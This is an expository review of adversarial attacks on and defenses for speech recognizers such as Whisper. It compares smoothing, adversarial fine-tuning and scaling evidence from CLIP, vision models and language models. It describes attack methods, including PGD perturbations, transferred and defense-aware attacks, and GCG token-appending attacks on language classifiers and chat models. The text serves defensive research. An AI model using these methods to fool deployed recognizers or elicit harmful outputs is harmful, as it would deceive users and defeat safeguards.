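The 40 dB perturbations in the Whisper test were about four times the guaranteed radius for this clip, yet smoothing undid most of their damage. One reason is that the guarantee is calculated for the worst possible classifier, whose errors in noise all lie beyond a single flat boundary in the direction of the attack. Whisper's errors presumably lie in many directions. The guarantee also covers only whether a whole transcript passes or fails, while an attack can spoil some words and leave others intact.

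Another possible reason is that the attack was too weak. The added noise changes on every run, so a gradient computed from one noisy copy is a poor guide to the next. An attacker who knows about the defense can target the smoothed model by averaging gradients over many copies. Olivier and Raj did this with 16 copies in 2021. Against DeepSpeech2 with noise of 0.02, fine-tuning and a word vote, plain PGD at 35 dB produced a WER of 29%, and the adapted version produced 34%. At 30 dB, the WERs were 39% and 46%. The undefended model's WER at 35 dB was 63%, so the defense kept most of its benefit, at least against this attack.

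They describe no attack adapted to the defense in the Whisper test, so 21.4% is a lower bound on the damage at 40 dB. A correction similar to DeepSpeech2's would still leave Whisper base far below 80%, but nobody has measured the effect on Whisper. Other defenses have lost more of their effectiveness when the attacker accounted for them. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), attacks on an audio language model still worked on shifted audio when the attackers included such shifts in the optimization.

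Recent work still shows a wide gap between proven and observed robustness. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) adds noise to a dialogue model's internal representation of the sound, more in some directions than in others. This raises the share of certified cases by up to 10 percentage points over equal noise in all directions. The proof requires a fixed noise pattern. A version that adapts the pattern to the input has no guarantee, but it resists attacks well beyond the range guaranteed for the fixed pattern.

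### Adversarial examples as training data for noisy speech

Conversely, training on small adversarial perturbations can improve recognition in ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) perturbed the input features of each batch of training speech with the fast gradient sign method, a single step of max-norm PGD. They then trained the model on both the original and the altered batch, using the correct labels for both.

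On Aurora-4, a test set of read newspaper sentences with simulated noise, average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. WER fell most on recordings with both noise and a different microphone, from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean speech from the original microphone, WER rose from 3.21% to 3.51%. On CHiME-4, which has real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

Random changes of the same size helped much less than adversarial ones. Sun and colleagues tested this in a setup where the model also learned to match the output of a second model that received clean versions of the same sentences. That setup alone had a WER of 9.70% on Aurora-4, which fell to 9.48% with randomly altered batches added and to 8.50% with adversarial ones. The comparison slightly favors the adversarial batches, because they were used to choose the size of the change. Still, the direction of the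 changes clearly mattered, and the extra training batches alone can't account for the gain.

They used a small convolutional network and 7,138 training sentences, already mixed with noise. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio may have less to gain. They also didn't attack the finished models, so their experiment shows a benefit in natural noise but doesn't show whether the models resisted attacks. Qi, Chen and Mao (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition Via Wavaugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, later tried to make a model resist both small perturbations and new recording conditions. They perturb the model's representation of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, instead of the waveform, and use ordinary augmented recordings to guide the perturbations.

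## What adversarial training buys and where it stops

Sun and colleagues made their extra training audio with a single gradient step, to help a recognizer in ordinary noise. Adversarial training as a defense uses stronger perturbations. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on recordings as they are, whereas adversarial training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower an estimate of the worst-case loss:

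$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \Big].$$

The expression being minimized is $R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon)$, the quantity that defines adversarial robustness.

### One training step and its cost

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. A training step runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of recordings with their correct transcripts.
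2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD against the model as it stands, which gives each recording its own perturbation.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the loss on the perturbed recordings against the correct transcripts. Many recipes add the loss on the clean recordings.
4. Change the weights to lower the total loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch. The old perturbations were the worst ones for the old weights, and the new weights may have other weaknesses.

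PGD accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Nafez and colleagues used ten PGD rounds per batch, each of which runs the model forward and backward, bringing the total to 12 such runs per batch instead of one. For Whisper medium, one pass over 30 hours of Polish speech took 2.91 hours on a single consumer GPU, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Training time rose about sevenfold rather than twelvefold, probably because PGD needs gradients for the audio but not for the weights.

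At those speeds, training the medium model for two or three passes over Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio would take roughly 130,000 to 200,000 GPU-hours instead of 19,000 to 29,000. The 2026 speech studies avoid this much computation by starting from a public model and adapting it on a small amount of audio.

### Many decisions in one recording

An image classifier makes one decision per input, whereas Whisper chooses every token from more than 50,000 possibilities. A single wrong token makes the transcript wrong, so an attacker needs only a perturbation large enough to change the most vulnerable one. Adversarial training therefore has to move the decision boundaries farther away for every token.

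Nafez and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial fine-tuning is too demanding because it requires a recognizer to resist every perturbation within the limit at every token. It also gives a decoder little training in recovering from a word that an attack has already changed, because the loss is computed as if all earlier tokens were correct.

### Perturbations made for a public model

Nafez and colleagues built their defense, TransferBreaker, for an organization that fine-tunes a public recognizer on its own speech data and keeps the resulting weights private. The attacker computes perturbations on the public model and reuses them against the private one. The researchers tested the defense with the same four models, three languages and 27 dB limit as in their attacks on undefended recognizers, and trained each model on about 30 hours of Common Voice recordings. The table gives averages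 over the 12 combinations of model and language.

| Fine-tuning | WER, clean speech | WER, reused perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker differs from standard adversarial fine-tuning mainly in where its perturbations come from. For about half the batches, it computes them on the frozen public model, exactly as the attacker would. For the rest, PGD follows a weighted mixture of the public model's gradient and the gradient of the model in training. The public model's gradient has more weight at first, but the weights gradually become equal.

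The loss also has an extra term. Let $h$ be the output of the encoder in training, $h_0$ the output of the public model's encoder, and $k$ the number of values in each. The total is

$$L(f(x), y) + 4\,L(f(x+\delta), y) + \frac{2.5}{k}\,\|h(x+\delta) - h_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The last term trains the encoder to respond to perturbed audio more like the public model responds to the clean recording. Removing it raised WER under reused perturbations by 1.7 to 4.7 points.

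TransferBreaker raises WER on clean speech by 2.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and standard adversarial fine-tuning raises it by 3.9. Models trained with either method are still more accurate on clean speech than the public versions, which average 24.5% WER, because fine-tuning on 30 hours of speech in the right language removes more errors than the defense adds. TransferBreaker takes about 1.8 times as long to train as the standard method, but the extra time doesn't explain its lead. Doubling the number of passes for standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered Whisper medium's WER on perturbed Polish speech only from 44.0% to 41.5%.

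### Attackers who know more about the defended model

Reused perturbations test resistance to an attacker who has never seen the defended model. Nafez and colleagues also tried attackers who know the defense and train their own copy of the defended model, and attackers who have its actual weights. These are the word error rates of models trained with TransferBreaker:

| What the attacker has | Whisper medium, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | XLSR, Polish | XLSR, Portuguese |
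|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 15.1% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| A defended copy trained on audiobooks | 44.1% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| A defended copy trained on the same speech | 48.6% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| The defended model's weights | 57.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | 61.0% |

On average, perturbations computed on the public model add 9 points to the clean error rate, while those computed on the defended model add 41. A test that used only perturbations from the public model would have missed more than three quarters of the increase in error.

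It would also have picked the wrong defense. Nafez and colleagues tried a simpler version of TransferBreaker that trains only on the public model's perturbations. For Whisper medium in Polish, this version had the lowest WER of the three methods when the attacker reused those perturbations, and the highest when the attacker had the defended weights:

| Training of Whisper medium | Reused perturbations | Attack on the defended model |
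|---|---|---|
| Public model's perturbations only | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Standard adversarial | 44.0% | 57.0% |

TransferBreaker's large lead over the standard method disappears in the last column, and the two methods stay within 0.6 points in all four combinations of model and language that Nafez and colleagues attacked directly. Adversarial training still helps against an attacker who has the weights. Ordinarily fine-tuned versions of the same models have error rates of 84% to 110% even under reused perturbations, and a direct attack could only raise them. But under direct attack the adversarially trained models still get more than half the words wrong, and a stronger attack than the 50 PGD steps used here might find worse perturbations.

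The direct attacks also give some reason to doubt that decoders are what makes speech hard to defend. After standard adversarial fine-tuning, reused perturbations gave Whisper medium an average WER of 43% in Polish and Portuguese, compared with 38% for XLSR, a CTC model with no decoder. When the attacker had the weights, the averages were 57% for Whisper and 58% for XLSR. A CTC model also outputs a long text, so the length of the output may matter more than how the model produces it.

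*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a more impressive result, but only for reused perturbations. On LibriSpeech, adversarial training cut the WER of Whisper small under PGD attack from 61.1% to 8.7%, while WER on clean speech rose from 4.75% to 5.72%. Three variants of the training gave similar results. The attacks were computed on the undefended public model and replayed to the defended ones, so the 8.7% doesn't show that new perturbations are hard to find. A stronger waveform attack, also computed on the public model, still produced a WER of 30.3%. Judging by the attacks on TransferBreaker, someone with the defended weights could probably raise the WER considerably further.

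Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a recognizer with *MixPGD*, which combines perturbations computed with and without the correct transcripts, and tested it against white-box attacks and perturbations transferred from other models. Under white-box attack, its WER was 4.1% lower than that of the best previous defense.

### Stabilizing a model before anyone knows its task

Adversarial training normally needs labelled speech and has to be repeated for every new task. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) did the computationally heavy part without labels. They used wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which are self-supervised, unlike Whisper, and tested them on classification (one label per clip) rather than transcription.

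The method uses 100 hours of untranscribed speech. For each recording, PGD searches for the 30 dB perturbation that moves the model's internal vectors the furthest, with most weight on the layers that move most. Training then reduces this movement, while a second term in the loss keeps the vectors for clean speech close to their original values. Developers can then freeze the model and train a small linear classifier on it for each task, using only clean examples.

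The reasoning is close to the flat-boundary calculation. If a perturbation moves the vector that the classifier receives by $r$, and the nearest decision boundary is at distance $m$, the answer cannot change as long as

$$\|r\|_2 < m.$$

Training the model reduces $r$. In an optional further step, Mousavi and colleagues adjust the classifier to increase $m$.

Over the 12 combinations of model and task, stabilizing the vectors raised accuracy under attack by 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. Adjusting the classifier raised accuracy under attack by another 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, for wav2vec 2.0 Large. The stabilized results do not include the adjusted classifier, and the last column shows results for adversarial training of the whole model on each task.

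| Task | Ordinary | Stabilized | Full adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a keyword | 95.2% / 5.5% | 93.7% / 62.2% | 91.0% / 82.9% |
| Recognizing a command's purpose | 94.1% / 2.7% | 92.8% / 61.0% | 90.8% / 77.5% |
| Identifying the speaker | 87.6% / 0.5% | 84.4% / 34.8% | 82.1% / 53.0% |
| Recognizing an emotion | 67.5% / 0.8% | 65.2% / 26.5% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

Both parts of the loss were necessary. When Mousavi and colleagues stabilized only the final layer of wav2vec 2.0, the average gain under attack fell from 43.8 to 22.6 points. The term that preserves the clean vectors matters because a model can keep its vectors still by ignoring much of the sound. Without that term, perturbations moved the vectors even less, but clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points and the gain under attack was only 13.5 points.

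This evaluation is the most demanding of the three from 2026. Mousavi and colleagues computed every perturbation on the defended model and its classifier, using four attacks, two of which were designed against this defense. A clip counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under all four attacks. Giving the attacks more steps and restarts did not lower accuracy further.

Full adversarial training protects better than stabilizing a model once and adjusting a classifier for each task, but it took 10.7 GPU-hours per task. Stabilizing the model took 18.9 GPU-hours and adjusting each classifier took 0.37, so this method uses less total compute for two or more tasks.

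Keyword spotting requires a single decision, and full adversarial training kept 82.9% of those decisions right. Whisper medium got more than half its words wrong after adversarial fine-tuning. This fits the idea that long outputs are hard to protect, but the attacks on Whisper allowed about twice the energy, and the two studies differ in almost everything else. The emotion task is another reason not to rely too much on the comparison, because accuracy under attack stayed below 40% even with only four possible answers.

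### Changes outside the training limit

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of perturbations that PGD generated during training. According to *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a paper on systems that identify speakers by voice, this protection weakens when the attacker uses a different perturbation size limit, threat model or algorithm.

The simplest limit is the size of the perturbation. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) trained a recognizer together with a denoising network. This defense lowered WER under PGD with 500 steps by an average of 45 points and raised clean WER by only 1.2 points. It barely helped when the attacker could change each sample by up to 0.1, which makes the perturbation very noticeable.

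Listeners would probably notice an attack of that size, so a failure there is not very worrying. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a more serious failure, on speech that still sounds normal. When the altered speech exceeded the waveform limit used in training, its adversarially trained Whisper models made nearly as many errors as the undefended model. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech got only about 5% of the words wrong.

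A limit on how much the waveform can change is a convenient substitute for requiring that people hear the same words, but the two are far from equivalent, because a slightly different voice or pace can change almost every sample in a recording without changing a word. Developers could train on more kinds of alteration, which would take more computation, but they would have to think of each kind before an attacker did.

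### Thirty hours and 680,000 hours

Adversarial training gives Whisper limited robustness to adversarial perturbations, which its 680,000 hours of web audio did not. Nafez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech hardly helped either, leaving a WER of about 82% on perturbations crafted on the public model. Thirty hours of standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered Whisper medium's WER to 44.0% on perturbed Polish speech from Common Voice, and TransferBreaker lowered it to 24.2%.

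Even less speech can be enough against this kind of attacker. With about two and a half hours of Finnish, expanded fourfold by ordinary augmentation, TransferBreaker lowered Whisper medium's WER on reused perturbations from 96.3% to 26.0%. Its WER on clean speech rose from 15.8% to 17.6%.

The likely reason is that PGD supplies examples that almost never occur in recordings. Ten PGD steps can find a perturbation that causes recognition errors, and training then pairs the perturbed audio with the correct transcript. Each pass through the data also generates new perturbations, so 30 hours of speech yield many more than 30 hours of distinct audio.

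Hours of adversarial fine-tuning are not interchangeable with hours of original training, though, because the fine-tuning started from models that could already transcribe speech. For Whisper, that ability came from 680,000 hours of training audio. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if developers used the adversarial objective on web-scale audio from the start.

### Effects on noisy and telephone speech

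A defense that undid Whisper's natural robustness would leave most users worse off, because they encounter far more background noise than attacks. Nafez and colleagues tested for this on the Polish recordings by adding many-voice babble at an SNR of 15 dB or compressing the speech with a mobile-telephone codec.

| Model and fine-tuning | Clean | Babble | Telephone codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
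| Whisper medium, TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| XLSR, ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| XLSR, TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS, ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS, TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

The defended models were worse on clean speech but better in five of the six altered conditions. In the sixth, Whisper medium in babble, they were only 0.3 points worse. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off in a much smaller recognizer. The telephone codec discards the highest frequencies, so the telephone result is also consistent with the finding on images that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail.

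These conditions are mild, however, and cover only part of natural robustness. The babble had about a thirtieth of the energy of the speech, whereas Whisper's clearest advantage over other models appeared in pub noise at signal-to-noise ratios below 10 dB. The training and test recordings also came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't test whether the defended models still handle unfamiliar accents, distant microphones or spontaneous conversation. A gain in babble doesn't rule out losses in other conditions, like the losses seen on images with altered contrast. Testing an adversarially trained Whisper on the natural conditions in Speech Robust Bench would show whether such losses occur.

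## What image and language models show about scale

OpenAI's image model CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text beside them on the web, much as Whisper learned from web audio and transcripts. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors, and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's. Like Whisper, CLIP can therefore be tested on datasets it never trained on.

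### CLIP under natural and optimized changes

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness, the measure Whisper's developers used, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), with ImageNet as the reference dataset. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses only 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier tests to support the claim that no training technique before CLIP had improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of images of objects in unusual positions, although adversarial training had been in use for years.

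Fang and colleagues investigated whether CLIP's advantage came from the number of images, their variety, the captions or the loss. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on these images and texts with CLIP's training method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as other ImageNet models, so the captions contributed little or nothing. In a second experiment, they took 15 million captioned web images and replaced the captions with class labels found by searching the text for class names. A network trained on these labels without any language model was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method.

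The number of images didn't explain the advantage either, since earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That leaves the variety of the images as the main cause. The evidence is cleaner than for Whisper, because these experiments changed the labels while keeping the images fixed.

But variety gave CLIP no resistance to optimized perturbations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) credits Mao and colleagues with the first study of such attacks on large vision-language models, and *Robust CLIP* (2024) cites their finding that CLIP is not robust to them. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on the same datasets. CLIP correctly classified 76.6% of images in ImageNet, 70.9% in ImageNetV2 and 71.7%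 in ObjectNet. When an attacker could change each color value by up to 4 steps out of 255, accuracy was 0% on all three datasets and on the 12 others attacked.

If a typical color value is half the maximum, a perturbation at that limit has an SNR of about 30 dB. This is stronger, relative to the signal, than the 35 and 40 dB perturbations used on Whisper, so the complete collapse doesn't mean that CLIP is weaker than Whisper.

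CLIP's tolerance of random noise is useful in the same indirect way as Whisper's. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA, a system in which a language model answers questions about an image using CLIP's vectors. Adding random noise to the image before LLaVA processed it barely affected performance on unattacked images and raised near-zero scores under attack to about the level of adversarially trained models. The benefit remained when attackers averaged over noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access.

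### More size and data without an adversary in training

One model's failure doesn't rule out a gradual benefit from scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after an attack, and averaged it over six kinds of attack. The table gives the change in attack success, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase.

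| Tenfold increase in | Each factor fitted alone | Both fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Parameters | −13.4 | −12.5 |

The two fits differ because developers usually train larger models on more images, so the effect estimated from the number of images alone includes some of the effect of model size. In the joint fit, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers attack success by only about 2 points, whereas going from the smallest model to the largest lowers it by about 27.

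For these attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues changed colors at random, laid patterns over images, added objects, and used existing sets of corrupted images and artistic renditions. They did not use model gradients and leave gradient attacks to future work, so these are not adversarial perturbations in the sense used for Whisper. Their result is mostly evidence about natural robustness, and CLIP's 0% shows how badly it could mislead if read as evidence about optimized attacks.

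The small effect of image count is also consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding, since the number of images doesn't measure their variety. DINOv2, a family of self-supervised models, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Its largest model had the lowest attack success rate of the 36 models, 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. However, the 36 models differ in architecture and training method as well as scale, so these fits provide limited evidence about causes.

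Language models allow a better test of size under optimized attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in many sizes. They fine-tuned versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam. Words can't be changed by a tiny amount, so their attacks append a few tokens to the text instead:

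- The random attack appends 10 random tokens and tries new ones until the model errs or the attempts run out.
- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the closest equivalent of PGD, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats.

Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On judging whether a film review was positive, the GCG attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. A lack of basic ability can't explain the spam result, because even the smallest models were at least 98% accurate on unaltered spam messages. On a task that required comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

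Two other studies also found no steady benefit from size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to make chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters give harmful answers, and finds that the advantage of size depends on the type of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. It compares versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, but the 3-billion-parameter model generally resisted attacks best. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but neither study gives reason to expect that size alone will reliably help.

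Larger Whisper models lost less accuracy under attack, but the language-model results suggest that this trend may not hold for still larger recognizers, or for other tasks and attacks.

### Adversarial training with more images

Scale has a clearer effect when training includes an adversary. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. For synthetic images of ideal quality, their formula for the loss is

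$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however large both become.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model correctly classified 73.71% of images attacked with changes of up to 8 color steps, almost 3 points above the previous record. The formula predicts slow improvement toward a ceiling near 90%. Getting close to that ceiling would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024.

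Part of the ceiling comes from the attack itself. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the model. Human accuracy was also about 90%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had made the original object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Three colleagues are a small panel, but speech recognizers should not face a similar limit at 40 dB, where the perturbation leaves the words perfectly clear to a listener.

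The strongest evidence for scale comes from larger photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained the AdvXL networks on up to about a billion web images, with perturbations of up to 4 color steps. In stages, they increased the network size, the number of images and the length of training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Training images | Length of training | Clean | Under PGD |
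|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | Standard | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million | Standard | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million | Standard | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| Large | Larger ImageNet, 13 million | Standard | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | Larger ImageNet, 13 million | 2.8 times | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | Larger ImageNet, 13 million | 2.8 times | 79.0% | 60.5% |
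| Large | Web, 400 million | 9 times | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | Web, 1.3 billion | 17 times | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Each change alone raised accuracy by only a point or two. On 1.3 million images, the huge network did no better than the large one, and longer training helped less and less. With more varied images, both a bigger network and longer training helped, and together the changes raised accuracy under PGD by 15 points.

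An even larger network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model. It also resisted perturbations under other limits better than earlier models. It was trained only against perturbations with a limit on the largest change to any value, but it reached 70.4% accuracy when the limit was on total energy instead, about 14 points above the previous best. Progress on the main test has since been slower. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented at a 2025 conference, reports 71.54%.

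### Where the resistance holds

Developers can also apply adversarial training to a finished model by fine-tuning it, as Nafez and colleagues did with Whisper. Mao and colleagues' method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP this way on ImageNet photographs. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on perturbed web images from the start. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attacks of up to 4 color steps.

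| Test set | CLIP | TeCoA (late, ImageNet) | ΔCLIP (from the start, web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% / 0% | 64.1% / 30.6% | 66.7% / 49.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| Sketches | 61.0% / 0% | 54.2% / 34.3% | 68.3% / 57.4% |
| Car models | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Satellite images | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

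Late training on a narrow dataset removed much of CLIP's natural robustness. Clean accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet but fell by about 30 points on ObjectNet. The model was also much less resistant to attack on other datasets than on ImageNet. ΔCLIP had better clean accuracy and resistance to attack on almost every dataset, but not on satellite images, where it got only 5% right under attack.

Adversarial fine-tuning on a single speech collection could affect Whisper as TeCoA affected CLIP, leaving it less accurate and more vulnerable to attack on other kinds of speech.

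ΔCLIP is a larger network than TeCoA's, so variety may not account for the whole difference. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by putting image encoders of equal size into LLaVA. They compared ordinary CLIP, a CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet by another method (FARE), and one of the AdvXL project's encoders, adversarially trained on web images and captions. Under their strongest attack, with changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy at answering questions about images was 0% with ordinary CLIP, 14.2% with FARE and 25.9% with the AdvXL encoder. On unaltered images it was 54.6%, 48.5% and 51.9%. The AdvXL encoder had broader training data than FARE and was also trained adversarially from the start, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

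Malik and colleagues conclude that captions were critical, since an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet labels did worse. But that encoder was also smaller and had seen far fewer images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

They also found that adversarial training can fail when it is applied to the wrong part of a model. When they adversarially trained LLaVA's language model but left its ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under their strongest attack was zero. Fine-tuning a whole Whisper model avoids this problem, but adversarially training only a language model attached to a frozen Whisper encoder might repeat it.

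### Attack and defense in language models

Howe and colleagues also adversarially trained their classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current model with GCG, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and then trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

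Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round used more computation, and the total computation was higher. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a preregistered analysis of the same kind of classifiers. On all three tasks studied, larger models reached a target level of resistance with less defensive computation relative to their original training. Adversarial training should therefore take up a smaller share of total computation as models grow.

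Attackers can spend more too. For a fixed attack success rate of 2%, Howe and colleagues related the attacker's computation $C_A$ to the defender's computation $C_D$ roughly as

$$C_A \propto C_D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If the defender doubles the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker can restore the old success rate by less than doubling the compute used for the attack. Howe and colleagues found that defenders had this disadvantage at every model size they studied. At a given level of defense, however, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, defense could eventually require less compute than attack.

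Increasing model size didn't make training on random disturbances an adequate substitute for training on optimized ones. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random tokens and then attacked them with GCG, small models became slightly more robust, with attack success falling from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model of any size reached the target after training on random tokens. Similarly, in the speech experiments, most targeted attacks still succeeded against models trained on noisy audio.

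For adversarial training to work, the training attacks also have to resemble the ones the model faces later. After training against attacks that add tokens to the end of a text, larger models resisted tokens inserted slightly earlier better than small models did, but no model size reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning.

Some language models can also be scaled by letting them reason for longer before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning, without adversarial training for the tasks they tested. The attack success rate fell toward zero in many cases, with important exceptions. This is the best evidence that more computation can improve adversarial robustness without adversarial training.

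Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if attackers have access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain this pattern. Reasoning can help a model reject a suspicious instruction only if the model has read the instruction correctly. Whisper has no such reasoning step, and a language model that receives a badly corrupted transcript may be unable to recover the words.

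### What would have to hold for speech

The case for scale in speech would rest on AdvXL and ΔCLIP. Their models were trained on adversarial examples throughout, and more varied web data improved resistance to attack while keeping much of the natural robustness. No published speech experiment is comparable. The adversarial training of Whisper used tens of hours of speech and started from a finished model.

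Compute is less of an obstacle to adversarial training than it seems. AdvXL did most of its training on small images with a single PGD step, then finished with full-size images and three steps. In a trial on ImageNet, one step during the long first stage gave the same accuracy under attack as three. Training with one step takes roughly twice the compute of ordinary training. At the speeds Nafez and colleagues measured, a first pass at adversarially training Whisper medium on its full dataset would take about 40,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, compared with up to 200,000 with ten steps. It is unknown whether one step is enough for speech. Speech also has no obvious equivalent of shrinking an image, since a lower sampling rate removes consonants and a shorter clip cuts sentences apart.

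A long, exact output is probably harder to protect from attack. With changes of up to 4 color steps, the captioning score of a LLaVA with a ΔCLIP encoder fell by 17%, from 120.1 to 100.1, while the score with ordinary CLIP fell from 121.7 to 4.4. But many captions can describe a picture well, whereas a transcript has to match the speaker's words. TextVQA, in which the system answers questions about writing in a photograph, is a closer comparison. The ΔCLIP version's accuracy there fell by 30%, from 42.7% to 29.8%. If reading a few words is harder to protect than describing a scene, whole transcripts may be harder still.

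The resistance would also have to extend to changes that keep the words but greatly alter the waveform, such as a slightly different voice. AdvXL's success under other limits is encouraging, but those limits all apply to changes in pixel values, so it provides little evidence about this kind of change in speech.

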